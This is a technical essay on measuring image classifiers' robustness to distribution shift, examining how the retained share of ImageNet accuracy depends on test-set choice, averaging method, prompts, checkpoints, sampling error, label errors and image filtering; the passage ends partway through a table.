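The share can exceed 100 percent, which looks like a mistake or a sign that the model benefits from the shift. ALIGN, one of the three models that passed Feuer and colleagues' 90 percent threshold, has a share of 120.7 percent on ImageNet-R. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021), which introduced ALIGN, reports zero-shot accuracies of 76.4 percent on ImageNet and 92.2 percent on ImageNet-R. CLIP's published scores give a share of 116.7 percent, and BASIC's give 111.7 percent.

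Much of the excess could come from the unmatched classes. ALIGN's accuracy on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes would settle this, but the published tables give only its accuracy on all 1,000. ResNet-50 is a rough substitute because its base accuracy is almost the same. It scores 92.1 percent on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes, and if ALIGN did equally well, its share on ImageNet-R would be 100.1 percent. A zero-shot classifier may be less accurate on different classes than ResNet-50 is, so this only indicates how much the denominator could matter.

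Pham and colleagues offer another explanation, that artworks can be easier to recognise because they often show a single object against a clean background, whereas an ordinary photograph may contain objects from several classes. But some models score lower on artworks. Noisy Student and Meta Pseudo Labels, which both learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, score 88.4 and 90.2 percent on ImageNet but only 74.9 and 72.7 percent on ImageNet-R, so they retain 84.7 and 80.6 percent of their ImageNet scores. Clean backgrounds seem to help only models that can already recognise objects in artworks such as cartoons.

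The two explanations could both be true, and comparing accuracy on matched classes would help tell them apart. If the retained share stayed above 100 percent, the shifted images would really be easier for that model.

CLIP's published accuracy is 77.2 percent on ImageNet-A and 76.2 percent on ImageNet, so it retains 101.3 percent of its ImageNet accuracy. But ImageNet-A covers only 200 of ImageNet's classes, and CLIP may well show a loss if its ImageNet accuracy is measured on the same classes. ImageNet-A also consists of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, which needn't be as difficult for a model with different training.

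### Which test sets enter the average

When Feuer and colleagues report a natural-shift share of 98.19 percent for ALIGN, the figure combines five results that differ widely. The 2021 paper on ALIGN gives three of the shifted accuracies, and Pham and colleagues give all five:

| Test set | ALIGN's accuracy (%) | Share of base accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 76.4 | – |
| ImageNet-R | 92.2 | 120.7 |
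| ImageNet-A | 75.8 | 99.2 |
| ObjectNet | 72.2 | 94.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 64.8 | 84.8 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 75.0 | 98.2 |

The average share of performance that ALIGN retains depends on which shifted test sets are included. ALIGN loses about 15 percent on ImageNet-Sketch, but it retains more than 100 percent on ImageNet-R, which offsets the loss. Removing ImageNet-R lowers the average to 92.6 percent, and removing ImageNet-Sketch raises it to 101.5 percent. The three shifted sets in ALIGN's own paper (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2) give 103.9 percent, so someone who read only that paper could conclude that ALIGN loses nothing under shift.

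These five sets have become a common choice. Cherti and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning*, average the same five, while Feuer and colleagues (2023) leave out ObjectNet. Using the same sets makes results easier to compare, but the sets may not represent the shifts a classifier will meet. Two of them consist wholly or largely of artwork, and the average arbitrarily gives each set a fifth of the weight. Feuer and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that an average can conceal large differences between shifts.

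A published average may also include test sets other than the ones it is said to cover. The abstract of the BASIC paper gives 84.3 percent as the model's average on the five shifted sets, but the five accuracies in its table average 84.1 percent. The average is 84.3 only if ordinary ImageNet is included as a sixth set. The difference is small because BASIC's shifted accuracies are close to its base accuracy of 85.7 percent. Including the base set would raise ResNet-50's average a great deal.

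Revising a single score can matter more. In the first version of their paper, Pham and colleagues reported 78.9 percent for BASIC on ObjectNet. Averaging the five test sets with that score gives the 97.29 percent retained that Feuer and colleagues report. A later version raises the ObjectNet score to 82.3 percent and leaves the other accuracies unchanged, which raises the percent retained to 98.1. The revision cuts ALIGN's lead over BASIC from 0.9 points to 0.1.

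Feuer and colleagues tested public models themselves instead of copying published scores, and their results sometimes differed from those scores. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 71.2 percent on ImageNet-A in their tests, against a published 77.2, and 75.9 percent on ImageNetV2, against a published 70.1. These differences partly cancel, so the share retained is 95.0 percent from their raw accuracies and 96.8 percent from the published ones. ALIGN and BASIC were not public, so the ranking of the three most robust models compares one new measurement with two published results.

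### Natural shifts and synthetic corruptions

The choice between natural and synthetic shifts affects the percentage retained more than the choice among natural shifts. In the summary by Feuer and colleagues, CLIP ViT-L/14 retains 93.8 percent of its accuracy on natural shifts and 67.6 percent on synthetic ones. The choice can also reverse a ranking, as it does in their results for two ResNet-50 networks, CLIP's image encoder used zero-shot and a network trained on adversarial images.

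| | CLIP ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy (%) | 59.8 | 44.3 |
| Average accuracy, natural shifts (%) | 42.3 | 17.2 |
| Retained share, natural shifts (%) | 70.7 | 38.8 |
| Average accuracy, synthetic shifts (%) | 23.9 | 28.6 |
| Retained share, synthetic shifts (%) | 39.9 | 64.7 |

CLIP's network retains far more of its accuracy than the adversarially trained network on natural shifts, but far less on synthetic ones. Their base accuracies differ by over 15 points, so the exact gaps in percent retained mean little, but the ranking by accuracy on the shifted images also reverses. A plausible reason is that adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to pixels, which are more like noise and blur than like a cartoon. An average over all the shifts would put the two networks much closer together and hide how much each one's performance depends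 on the type of shift.

Feuer and colleagues calculate the synthetic average from three scores. Two come from ImageNet-C, tested once with the corruptions applied in memory and once with corrupted pictures saved as JPEG files. The third comes from Stylized-ImageNet, in which a program repaints ImageNet photographs in other artistic styles. ImageNet-C therefore has two thirds of the weight. Counting it only once, as the mean of its two scores, would lower CLIP ViT-L/14 from 67.6 to 62.3 percent and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 64.7 to 54.5 percent, because both do much worse on Stylized-ImageNet, where the ResNet-50 keeps only 23.8 percent of its base accuracy.

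The way the corrupted images are stored can change which model retains more of its accuracy. FixResNeXt101-V2, a convolutional network trained on about a billion images, has a base accuracy of 86.4 percent. It retains 84.1 percent of that when the program corrupts the images in memory, and 69.0 percent when it reads them from saved JPEG files. CLIP ViT-L/14 retains 80.0 and 76.2 percent, so FixResNeXt is ahead by four points on the first test and behind by seven on the second, although both tests are called ImageNet-C. JPEG compression is the likely cause of the lower retention, because it discards some detail and so adds a second corruption to the intended one.

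### Means of ratios and ratios of means

All five rows of ALIGN's table have the same denominator, so averaging the accuracies and then dividing gives the same result as averaging the five retained percentages. With matched classes, each test set has its own denominator, and the order matters. Suppose a classifier falls from 90 to 45 percent on one set of classes and from 40 to 36 percent on another. It retains 50 percent of its accuracy on the first set and 90 percent on the second, for a mean of 70 percent. Dividing the mean accuracies instead, 40.5 by 65, gives 62.3 percent.

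For $m$ test sets with base accuracies $b_i$ and shifted accuracies $s_i$, the two averages are

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i}{b_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sum_i b_i}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\frac{s_i}{b_i},\quad w_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}.$$

The second formula shows that a ratio of means is an average of the shares, with more weight on the test sets where base accuracy is high. In the example, the weights are 69 and 31 percent. The mean of ratios weights each shift equally, which suits a statement about the typical shift. But it gives full weight to a share with a small denominator, where a few images more or less can change the result considerably. Either average is acceptable if the report identifies which one it uses.

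A third method pools all the images and divides the pooled accuracy by the base accuracy, which weights each test set by its size. By the counts in Pham and colleagues, ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 of the 116,963 images in the five natural sets, or 44 percent, and ImageNet-A has only 6 percent. Applied to the raw accuracies from Feuer and colleagues, pooling lowers the share retained by CLIP ViT-L/14 from 95.0 to 92.2 percent and that retained by EfficientNet-L2 from 80.7 to 71.4 percent. EfficientNet-L2 loses so much because sketches are its weakest set and ImageNet-A is its strongest. There is little reason to pool here, because the number of sketches that Wang and colleagues collected doesn't indicate how often a classifier will encounter one.

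### Prompts, image resolution, severity and checkpoints

A zero-shot classifier's accuracy depends on the words that describe the classes. One common method, prompt ensembling, puts each class name into several templates, such as "A photo of a {classname}", and averages the resulting text vectors. According to ALIGN's 2021 paper, ensembling raises the model's ImageNet accuracy by 2.9 points, which implies an accuracy of 73.5 percent without it.

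The effect of ensembling on the share depends on how much it raises accuracy on shifted images. For small changes, the relative change in the share is roughly the relative change in shifted accuracy minus the relative change in base accuracy. If ensembling did nothing for the shifted sets, it lowered ALIGN's share from 102.1 to 98.2 percent, even though it improved the classifier. If it added the same 2.9 points to the shifted average as to base accuracy, the share barely changed, from 98.1 to 98.2 percent. The true effect could fall outside this range, since a prompt that mentions photos may suit some test sets better than others.

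The wording of class names and prompts changes the share more directly when it affects only one of the two accuracies. Pham and colleagues used ImageNet's class names and prompts for ObjectNet, and they suspect that names written for ObjectNet would give better results. Each additional point on ObjectNet would raise BASIC's five-set average by 0.2 points and its share by 0.23 points, with no change in base accuracy.

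Duplicate class names can raise the percent retained. Feuer and colleagues noted in 2023 that the ImageNet class names written by OpenAI, CLIP's developer, include "missile" twice and "sunglasses" twice. Classes with identical descriptions have identical text vectors, so the model can't tell them apart, which lowers base accuracy on the full list. The duplicates don't lower accuracy on a shifted test set that includes at most one class from each pair, provided the evaluator also removes the duplicate from the possible answers.

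Image resolution is easy to overlook because it often appears only in a model's name. Pham and colleagues ran BASIC on images 224 pixels wide. They expected larger images to improve its accuracy but preferred to use the computing power elsewhere. They compare it with CLIP ViT-L/14-336, which takes images 336 pixels wide and scores 76.2 percent on ImageNet. Feuer and colleagues give the same 76.2 percent for CLIP ViT-L/14 in their table of raw accuracies but 75.5 percent in their summary, and the lower figure may belong to the version for smaller images. Dividing their average accuracy under shift by 75.5 instead of 76.2 raises the share of accuracy CLIP retains from 95.0 to 95.9 percent. This difference comes only from changing the denominator. To measure the effect of resolution, an evaluator would have to run one model at both sizes on every test set.

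For synthetic corruptions, the evaluator also chooses the severity. Suppose a classifier with 75 percent base accuracy scores 70, 65, 55, 40 and 25 percent on ImageNet-C's five levels, from mildest to harshest. Averaged over all five levels, it retains 68 percent of its base accuracy, but it would retain 93 percent if tested only at level 1 and 33 percent if tested only at level 5. Two classifiers can also have the same average when one declines steadily and the other drops sharply only at the last level.

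Accuracy on ordinary and shifted images can move in opposite directions between checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. When Pham and colleagues continued to train BASIC models on labelled ImageNet pictures, accuracy in the most extreme case rose 3 points on ImageNet but fell 8.3 points on ImageNet-R. An evaluator who picks the checkpoint with the best accuracy on ordinary images may therefore report a much lower percentage retained than one who picks the checkpoint with the best accuracy on shifted images.

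Picking a checkpoint by its shifted accuracy also tends to inflate the reported score, because the best of several results is often partly luck. In their 2023 experiments, Feuer and colleagues trained each model for 256 epochs (passes through the training data), tested it every 32 epochs and reported the best average shifted accuracy among these checkpoints. If eight checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would be about 1.4 points too high on average. Successive checkpoints of one model are not independent, so the real bias is probably smaller, but it always favours the model. Selecting the checkpoint on separate images would avoid this bias.

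### Sampling error

Even with every setting fixed, a test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different share. The delta method, a standard approximation in statistics, gives the size of this error for a ratio. Let $s$ be the shifted accuracy on $n_S$ images and $b$ the base accuracy on $n_B$ images, both as fractions. The variance of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent images is $p(1-p)/n$, so its variance relative to $p^2$ is $(1-p)/(np)$. For a ratio of two independent accuracies, the relative variances add up to a good approximation, which gives the standard error

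$$\mathrm{SE}(R)\approx R\,\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{n_S\,s}+\frac{1-b}{n_B\,b}}.$$

For instance, a classifier might score 65 percent on the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2 and 76 percent on the 50,000 validation images, for a share of 85.5 percent. The two terms under the root are 0.000054 and 0.000006, so the standard error is 0.66 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.3 points either way. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the shifted set, so testing the classifier on an unlimited number of ordinary images would only narrow the interval to 1.2 points either way.

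Matching the classes reduces the number of ordinary images, but this usually adds little uncertainty. The 200 classes of ImageNet-R have 10,000 validation images, and the interval around ResNet-50's share of 39.2 percent is 0.6 points either way. Shorter class lists add more uncertainty. With 100 classes, ImageNetV2 shrinks to 1,000 images and the validation set to 5,000. At the accuracies in the example above, the interval widens to 4.1 points either way, enough to hide many of the differences that papers report between models.

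Feuer and colleagues published intervals in 2022 for their accuracies, but not for the shares. The intervals range from 0.5 points either way on most test sets to 1.5 on ImageNet-A. Averaging over several sets partly cancels the errors. Treating ALIGN's five results as independent gives an interval of about 0.6 points around 98.2 percent, so the second decimal in 98.19 is not meaningful. Selecting different test sets from the same five changes the share far more, from 92.6 to 103.9 percent. The interval is probably slightly too narrow even as a measure of sampling error, because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share some drawings.

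The formula needs a correction when the two accuracies come from the same images, as they do for synthetic corruptions. An image that is easy when clean tends to be easy when blurred, so the errors in the two accuracies partly cancel in the ratio. If a fraction $p_{11}$ of the $n$ images is right both times, the quantity under the root becomes

$$\frac{1-s}{n\,s}+\frac{1-b}{n\,b}-\frac{2\,(p_{11}-s\,b)}{n\,s\,b}.$$

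In the earlier example of 100 images, the classifier got 80 right when they were clean, 60 when they were corrupted, and 54 in both conditions. It therefore retained 75 percent of its accuracy, with an interval of about plus or minus 12 points with the correction and 14 without it.

ImageNet-C contains 3.75 million images, but they are 75 corrupted versions of each of 50,000 photographs. Treating these images as independent can make the confidence interval much too narrow. A bootstrap over the photographs is safer. The evaluator draws 50,000 photographs at random, allowing repeats, takes every corrupted version of each one and recalculates the share retained. After a thousand or so repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

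The bootstrap can also compare two models. The evaluator uses each random draw for both models and records the difference between their shares. This is better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because both models are tested on the same images, so an unusually hard sample tends to lower both shares.

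## What the lost accuracy consists of

Even a precise measurement of the retained share doesn't show why the rest of the accuracy was lost. ResNet-50 keeps 83.4 percent of its accuracy on ImageNetV2. The missing 16.6 percent may partly reflect sensitivity to whatever change the test set represents, but a classifier also scores lower if the new images are harder for unrelated reasons, if more of their labels are wrong or ambiguous, or if someone picked the images because similar classifiers had failed on them.

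### ImageNetV2 and the annotators' votes

ImageNetV2 is a good test case because it has no intended change. Recht and colleagues tried to repeat the original procedure, so a perfect replication would have given nearly every classifier a share close to 100 percent. Instead, AlexNet retained 77.9 percent (44.0/56.5) and PNASNet, the best model in the comparison, 87.1 percent (72.2/82.9). To look for the cause, they split the drop into three parts. With $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ for the distributions behind the old and new images,

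$$\mathrm{acc}_B-\mathrm{acc}_S=(\mathrm{acc}_B-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal{D}})+(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal{D}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal{D}'})+(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal{D}'}-\mathrm{acc}_S).$$

The first bracket is how much years of tuning on the validation set have inflated scores on it. The second comes from the real difference between the two kinds of image, and the third is sampling error, which is small here.

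Later models gained slightly more on the new images than on the old ones. If tuning to the old images were the main cause of the lost accuracy, they should have gained less, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates from their pool, the models regained their original accuracies almost exactly.

The team had tried to match the new images to the validation set in difficulty. To do this, they used selection frequency, the fraction of Mechanical Turk workers who tick an image when asked which pictures in a grid contain a given object, such as a goldfish. If 40 percent of the goldfish pictures in the validation set had a selection frequency between 60 and 80 percent, then four of the ten new goldfish pictures were chosen from that range too.

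*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports a flaw in this matching. Most images had votes from only about ten workers, so the votes give a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image. A photograph with eight votes out of ten may be one that 80 percent of all workers would select, or a less clear one that got a high count by chance. Unclear pictures are common among unfiltered Flickr candidates, so chance often explains a high count there. ImageNet's photographs had already been selected for clarity, so one with eight votes is more likely to have got a low count by chance. Matching by votes therefore pairs clearer old images with less clear new ones, even though the votes are unbiased.

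The paper works through a simplified case. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of true selection frequencies in ImageNet and $p_F$ the distribution among the Flickr candidates, and suppose they follow the beta distributions $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ and $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$, which are standard curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Matching on the votes of $n$ workers then produces a test set with the distribution

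$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_F.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29 percent of this mixture is unfiltered Flickr images. Forty workers would reduce that to 9 percent, but no finite number of workers would remove it entirely.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the effect on the real images by showing all of ImageNetV2 and part of the ImageNet validation set to new workers, 40 for each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for ImageNet and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2. In the original measurements, it had been 71 percent for ImageNet and 73 percent for ImageNetV2.

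They then estimated how accurate each model would be if ImageNetV2's images had the same selection frequencies as ImageNet's. The simplest estimate reweights the images by their observed votes, which leaves some of the bias in place. Two other estimates are meant to remove it. One uses the jackknife, which estimates the bias by leaving out one worker at a time, and the other fits a model of the true frequencies behind the votes. The retained shares in the last column are relative to the tested models' average accuracy on the validation set, about 78 percent.

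| Estimate | Average drop (points) | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 | 85.0 |
| Reweighted by observed votes | 5.7 | 92.7 |
| Jackknife | 4.6 | 94.1 |
| Fitted model of true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 95.4 |

(The accuracies in the paper's appendix give an uncorrected drop nearer 12.7 points, or a share of about 84 percent. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

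On the last estimate, which has a range of 93.5 to 97.3 percent, about 70 percent of the apparent loss comes from a mismatch in how readily people pick out the labelled object. The correction also weakens one of Recht and colleagues' arguments. Before it, each point gained on the validation set went with a gain of 1.13 points on ImageNetV2. After it, the figure is 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer clearly gain more on the new images. Equal gains would still give no evidence that tuning inflated the later models' scores.

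The 3.6-point estimate is less certain than the existence of the bias. Engstrom and colleagues screened and paid their workers differently, and their grids contained more ImageNet photographs, which may be why the workers selected more images overall. The original votes show the bias, since using five per image instead of ten widens the gap from 12 to 14 points, but they are too few to estimate the whole correction. Some bias may also remain, because the model of the votes does not account for differences in how readily workers select an image. Accounting for these differences would probably shrink the gap further.

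The corrected figure is the better one to quote for how well classifiers handle new photographs of the same clarity. It doesn't measure how well they handle less clear ones, and a user whose photographs resemble ImageNetV2 will still see the full drop in accuracy.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Workers may pass over an image because it is unclear or because its label is wrong, and selection frequency doesn't separate the two. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked the validation set's labels more directly by having seven trained annotators draw boxes around the noticeable objects in all 50,000 images. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8 percent of images that contain no ImageNet class.

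Wrong labels lower accuracy, but they don't necessarily lower the retained share. Suppose a fraction $e$ of the labels in a test set is wrong. A classifier gives the recorded label on a fraction $a$ of the correctly labelled images and on a fraction $g$ of the wrongly labelled ones. Its measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}=(1-e)\,a+e\,g.$$

If $g$ is zero, the share falls only if the shifted test set has more wrong labels than the ordinary one. When both sets have the same $e$, the factor $1-e$ cancels in the ratio.

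For classifiers trained on ImageNet, however, $g$ is far from zero on the validation set. EVA-02, the most accurate model that Volkov and colleagues tested, agrees with 91.33 percent of the original labels on images that contain an ImageNet class. Its accuracies on the subsets imply that it gave the recorded label on at least a third of the wrongly labelled images, presumably because the training labels contain similar mistakes. These matches add at least 2.9 points to its base accuracy. On a new test set with as many wrong labels, but of kinds it hadn't learned, it would retain about 97 percent of its accuracy even if it recognised objects just as well.

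Volkov and colleagues also estimated how many labels are wrong in the shifted sets. They took the images on which two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer contradicted the label. They did the same on ImageNet with the new annotations, where a contradiction is the models' fault, and attributed the excess on the shifted set to its labels. As a percentage of all the images in each set, the results are:

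| Test set | Wrong labels, estimated minimum (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.6 |
| ObjectNet | 2.3 |

The paper presents these as lower bounds, assuming that the two models behave on the shifted images as they do on ImageNet. That is a strong assumption, because the shifted test sets were designed to make models behave differently. If an odd camera angle leads both models to the same mistake, the method counts their mistake as a labeling error.

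Human relabelling also suggests that wrong labels account for part of the drop on ImageNetV2. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examines the images that all 66 supervised classifiers in a group get wrong. The original validation set has 1,892 such images (3.8 percent), and about 61 percent of them are mislabelled. ImageNetV2 has 726 (7.3 percent), and 67 percent of them are mislabelled. Mislabelled images that every classifier gets wrong therefore make up about 2.3 percent of the validation set and 4.8 percent of ImageNetV2, a difference that could explain some 2.5 points of the drop. This estimate is rough because two teams relabelled the two sets using different methods. It also can't simply be added to the correction for selection frequency, since workers would have ticked many of these images less often.

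Even a correctly labeled image can be a poor test. One validation image is labeled "computer mouse" but also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone, all of them ImageNet classes, and a classifier that answers "desk" gets no credit. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that models do considerably worse on images with several objects. In nearly a third of these images, the labeled object isn't the one people considered the main one.

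ImageNetV2 seems to have many images that fit more than one label. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), by Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, the source of the corrected labels that Guo used, assigns multiple labels to about 48 percent of ImageNetV2's images. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the accuracy drop to a higher proportion of such images than in the original set. Such images are hard to count consistently. Estimates for the original validation set alone range from 11 percent in an earlier relabelling to 33.3 percent in the work of Volkov and colleagues, whose annotators at first tried to label every visible object. To settle how much of the drop is due to ambiguity, both test sets would have to be labelled under the same instructions.

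### Images kept because a classifier failed

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately made ImageNet-A difficult for one network, ResNet-50. They removed a photograph if the network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence. ResNet-50's retained share would therefore have been close to zero whatever the photographs showed.

An invented example shows how this can distort a comparison. Two classifiers each get 750 of 1,000 photographs right, and they are both right on 680. Someone uses the first classifier as a filter and keeps only the 250 photographs it gets wrong. The second is right on 70 of these, or 28 percent, so it retains 37 percent of its accuracy while the first retains none. Using the second as the filter would reverse the result, so the gap comes entirely from the choice of filter.

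Other networks of that period did little better than the filter. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that was not used to select the images, scored about 2 percent on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the networks shared weaknesses, such as relying on a wooden background to recognise a nail. The low score doesn't show how common photographs that fool these networks are, because the images were filtered first. For dragonflies, the filter removed 89 percent of the downloaded images before anyone looked at the rest.

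The filter also affects the trend across models. Classifiers no better than ResNet-50 are likely to score near zero, while much stronger ones can score far higher. EfficientNet-L2 reaches 84.9 percent on ImageNet-A, although its base accuracy is only about 12 points above ResNet-50's. A plot of shifted against base accuracy should therefore be almost flat up to about ResNet-50's accuracy and then bend sharply upwards. The position of the bend depends on the network that did the filtering. A stronger filter would move it to the right, and models that now look robust would retain a low share of their accuracy.

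A filter of this kind can also collect wrong labels, because a classifier that correctly recognises a mislabelled object counts as having failed. When Guo applied a version of the ImageNet-A rule to the validation images of the same 200 classes, 24.1 percent of the images it kept had wrong labels, compared with 6.5 percent of all the images. The released ImageNet-A seems to have avoided most of this problem, probably because students checked the images by hand. One annotator who labelled a sample of 200 images without seeing any model's answers found 10 percent wrong, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 16 percent. However, the annotator couldn't decide on 60 of the images, so the share of wrong labels in the sample could be anywhere from 7 percent, if all 60 labels are right, to 37 percent, if all are wrong.

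Label errors matter more for a strong model than for a weak one. If 10 percent of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong and a model never reproduces them, its accuracy can't exceed 90 percent. That limit explains almost nothing about DenseNet-121's 2 percent accuracy, but it could explain a large part of EfficientNet-L2's remaining errors.

Guo found that correcting labels can change classifiers' measured effective robustness from negative to positive. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Correcting its labels raised the average effective robustness of 22 zero-shot classifiers from −3.7 to +2.1 points. However, AI models made some of the corrections, and on the half of the images that people had relabelled, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative.

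### One change at a time

Even when the labels are right and nobody filtered the images with a classifier, a natural shift usually changes more than one thing. ObjectNet varies the room, the camera angle and the object's rotation together. By design, this removes any help a classifier gets from typical surroundings, but one can't tell from a low share of accuracy retained how much of the loss is due to the surroundings and how much to the pose.

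When Volkov and colleagues cropped each validation image to its largest object, accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 11.0 points, depending on the model. This suggests that the surroundings had helped, although a tight crop also makes the object look larger than usual. ObjectNet's labels are a further problem, because they record which object a worker was asked to photograph. In Guo's audit of the ObjectNet pictures included in ImageNet-Hard, the annotator judged 66 percent of the labels wrong. Guo points out that some of these labels may be correct but name objects that nobody could recognise from the picture. The audited pictures were also selected because classifiers failed on them, so the figure doesn't apply to ObjectNet as a whole.

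Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, make the same complaint about hand-collected test sets in general, including OOD-CV, a set of real photographs with labelled shifts such as weather. Collectors can label a picture "snow", but they can't easily ensure that snow is all that sets it apart. The alternative in *CNS-Bench* is to generate the pictures. A diffusion model, which produces images from text, gets a small set of additional weights for each combination of class and shift. With $\theta$ for the model's own weights, the picture comes from

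$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}},$$

where LoRA is the name of the technique and the scale $s$ controls the strength of the shift. Raising $s$ adds more snow to what is otherwise much the same picture, because the additional weights stay off during the early steps that fix its layout. The published set covers 14 shifts of style and weather at five levels each.

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can change from one shift to another and with the strength of the same shift. A single retained share for "snow" therefore depends on how much snow the test set contains. They also record each image's failure point, the smallest shift strength $s$ at which the classifier gets it wrong. Unlike the retained share, the failure point describes individual images.

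Some of the accuracy lost on generated images has causes other than the shift being tested. Over 100 classes, ResNet-50 classifies only 74 percent of the unshifted generated images correctly, and 68 percent if the generator works from a plain text prompt. Accuracy on the shifted images should therefore be divided by accuracy on the unshifted generated images. Otherwise, the percent retained will also reflect the change from photographs to generated images.

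A strong shift can also erase the object, which leaves a picture with a wrong label. In a hand-labelled sample, a CLIP filter removed 90 percent of such pictures but also 36 percent of the valid ones. The discarded valid pictures were often hard to classify, so discarding them made ResNet-50's accuracy drop look smaller than it was, the opposite of the effect in ImageNet-A. The filter in *CNS-Bench* combines CLIP with DINOv2, a self-supervised model, and discards only 12 percent of the valid pictures. It may still favour classifiers that resemble those two models.

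### What people retain

If people also lose accuracy on a shifted set, some of the loss may come from the images and labels rather than from a weakness of the classifier. On ImageNetV2, people retained close to 100 percent of their accuracy in the experiment that Taori and colleagues cite, compared with about 85 percent for the models.

This may be consistent with the finding that workers select ImageNetV2's images less often, because the tasks are different. The workers glanced at grids of 48 small pictures for a few cents, while a person in an accuracy test can study one picture at a time. An image may be unclear enough that fewer workers select it but still be recognisable. On this reading, the difference in selection frequency explains why ImageNetV2 is harder than ImageNet, and the human result suggests that a good enough classifier could avoid most of the loss.

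Estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A is about 90 percent, so people retain at least that share of their base accuracy, which can't exceed 100 percent. DenseNet-121 retains about 2 percent. The comparison favors people, however, because the photographs were selected to be ones that a network misclassified and a student found clear. If Guo's estimate of the label errors is right, most of the 10 percent that people miss could be mislabeled.

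Human accuracy also depends on who takes the test and how the researchers mark it. The main study is *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), by Shankar and colleagues. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), they measured human accuracy on 1,000 images, and a panel of five experts reviewed the answers of both people and models. Reviewers can credit any object that is in the picture, whereas models are usually scored only against the recorded label. Comparing reviewed human scores with the models' usual scores would therefore count ambiguous labels against the models alone. With only 1,000 images, the 95 percent interval for a person who is right 95 percent of the time is also about 1.4 points either way, so the test could miss a loss of about a point.

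A human share of 100 percent doesn't mean the images are easy, either, since people may miss just as many in the ordinary set. People can't identify some images at all. One validation image was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from a sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues corrected the label only after a reverse image search led them to the photographer, a wildlife biologist in Utah.

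## Why the share depends on base accuracy

On most shifted test sets, a model that is more accurate on ordinary images retains a larger share of its accuracy, even if it is no more robust than other models of its kind. This would be a problem even if the labels were perfect and nobody had filtered the images with a classifier, because it results from dividing one accuracy by another when the two rise together.

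### A trend line that misses the origin

Suppose researchers test many classifiers, plot shifted accuracy $y$ against base accuracy $x$ (both as fractions), and find that the points lie on a straight line, $y=ax+b$. Dividing by $x$ gives the share that a model on the line retains:

$$R=100\times\left(a+\frac{b}{x}\right).$$

If $b$ is zero, every model retains the same share. If $b$ is negative, the term $b/x$ subtracts less as $x$ grows, so the share rises with base accuracy. If $b$ is positive, the share falls as base accuracy rises.

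With $a=1.1$ and $b=-0.20$, a model with 60 percent base accuracy scores 46 percent on the shifted images and retains 76.7 percent. A model with 80 percent base accuracy scores 68 percent and retains 85.0 percent. Both models lie exactly on the line, so the second looks more robust only because its base accuracy is higher. With $a=0.7$ and $b=0.1$, the order reverses, and the models retain 86.7 and 82.5 percent.

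The trend doesn't have to be straight. For any smooth trend $y=T(x)$, the share (as a fraction) changes with base accuracy at the rate

$$\frac{1}{x}\left(T'(x)-\frac{T(x)}{x}\right),$$

so it rises wherever the next point of base accuracy brings in more shifted accuracy than the average point so far. A student's average mark behaves the same way, rising whenever a new mark beats the old average.

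Straight lines can't hold over the whole range of accuracies. The one with $a=1.1$ and $b=-0.20$ gives a model with 15 percent base accuracy a shifted accuracy below zero. Researchers therefore usually stretch both axes before they fit a line. The probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, turns an accuracy $p$ into the point on a standard normal curve that has a fraction $p$ of the area to its left, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The logit transform, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, has a similar effect. Here are five models on a probit line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5:

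| Base accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Retained share (%) | Errors multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 50.9 | 1.2 |
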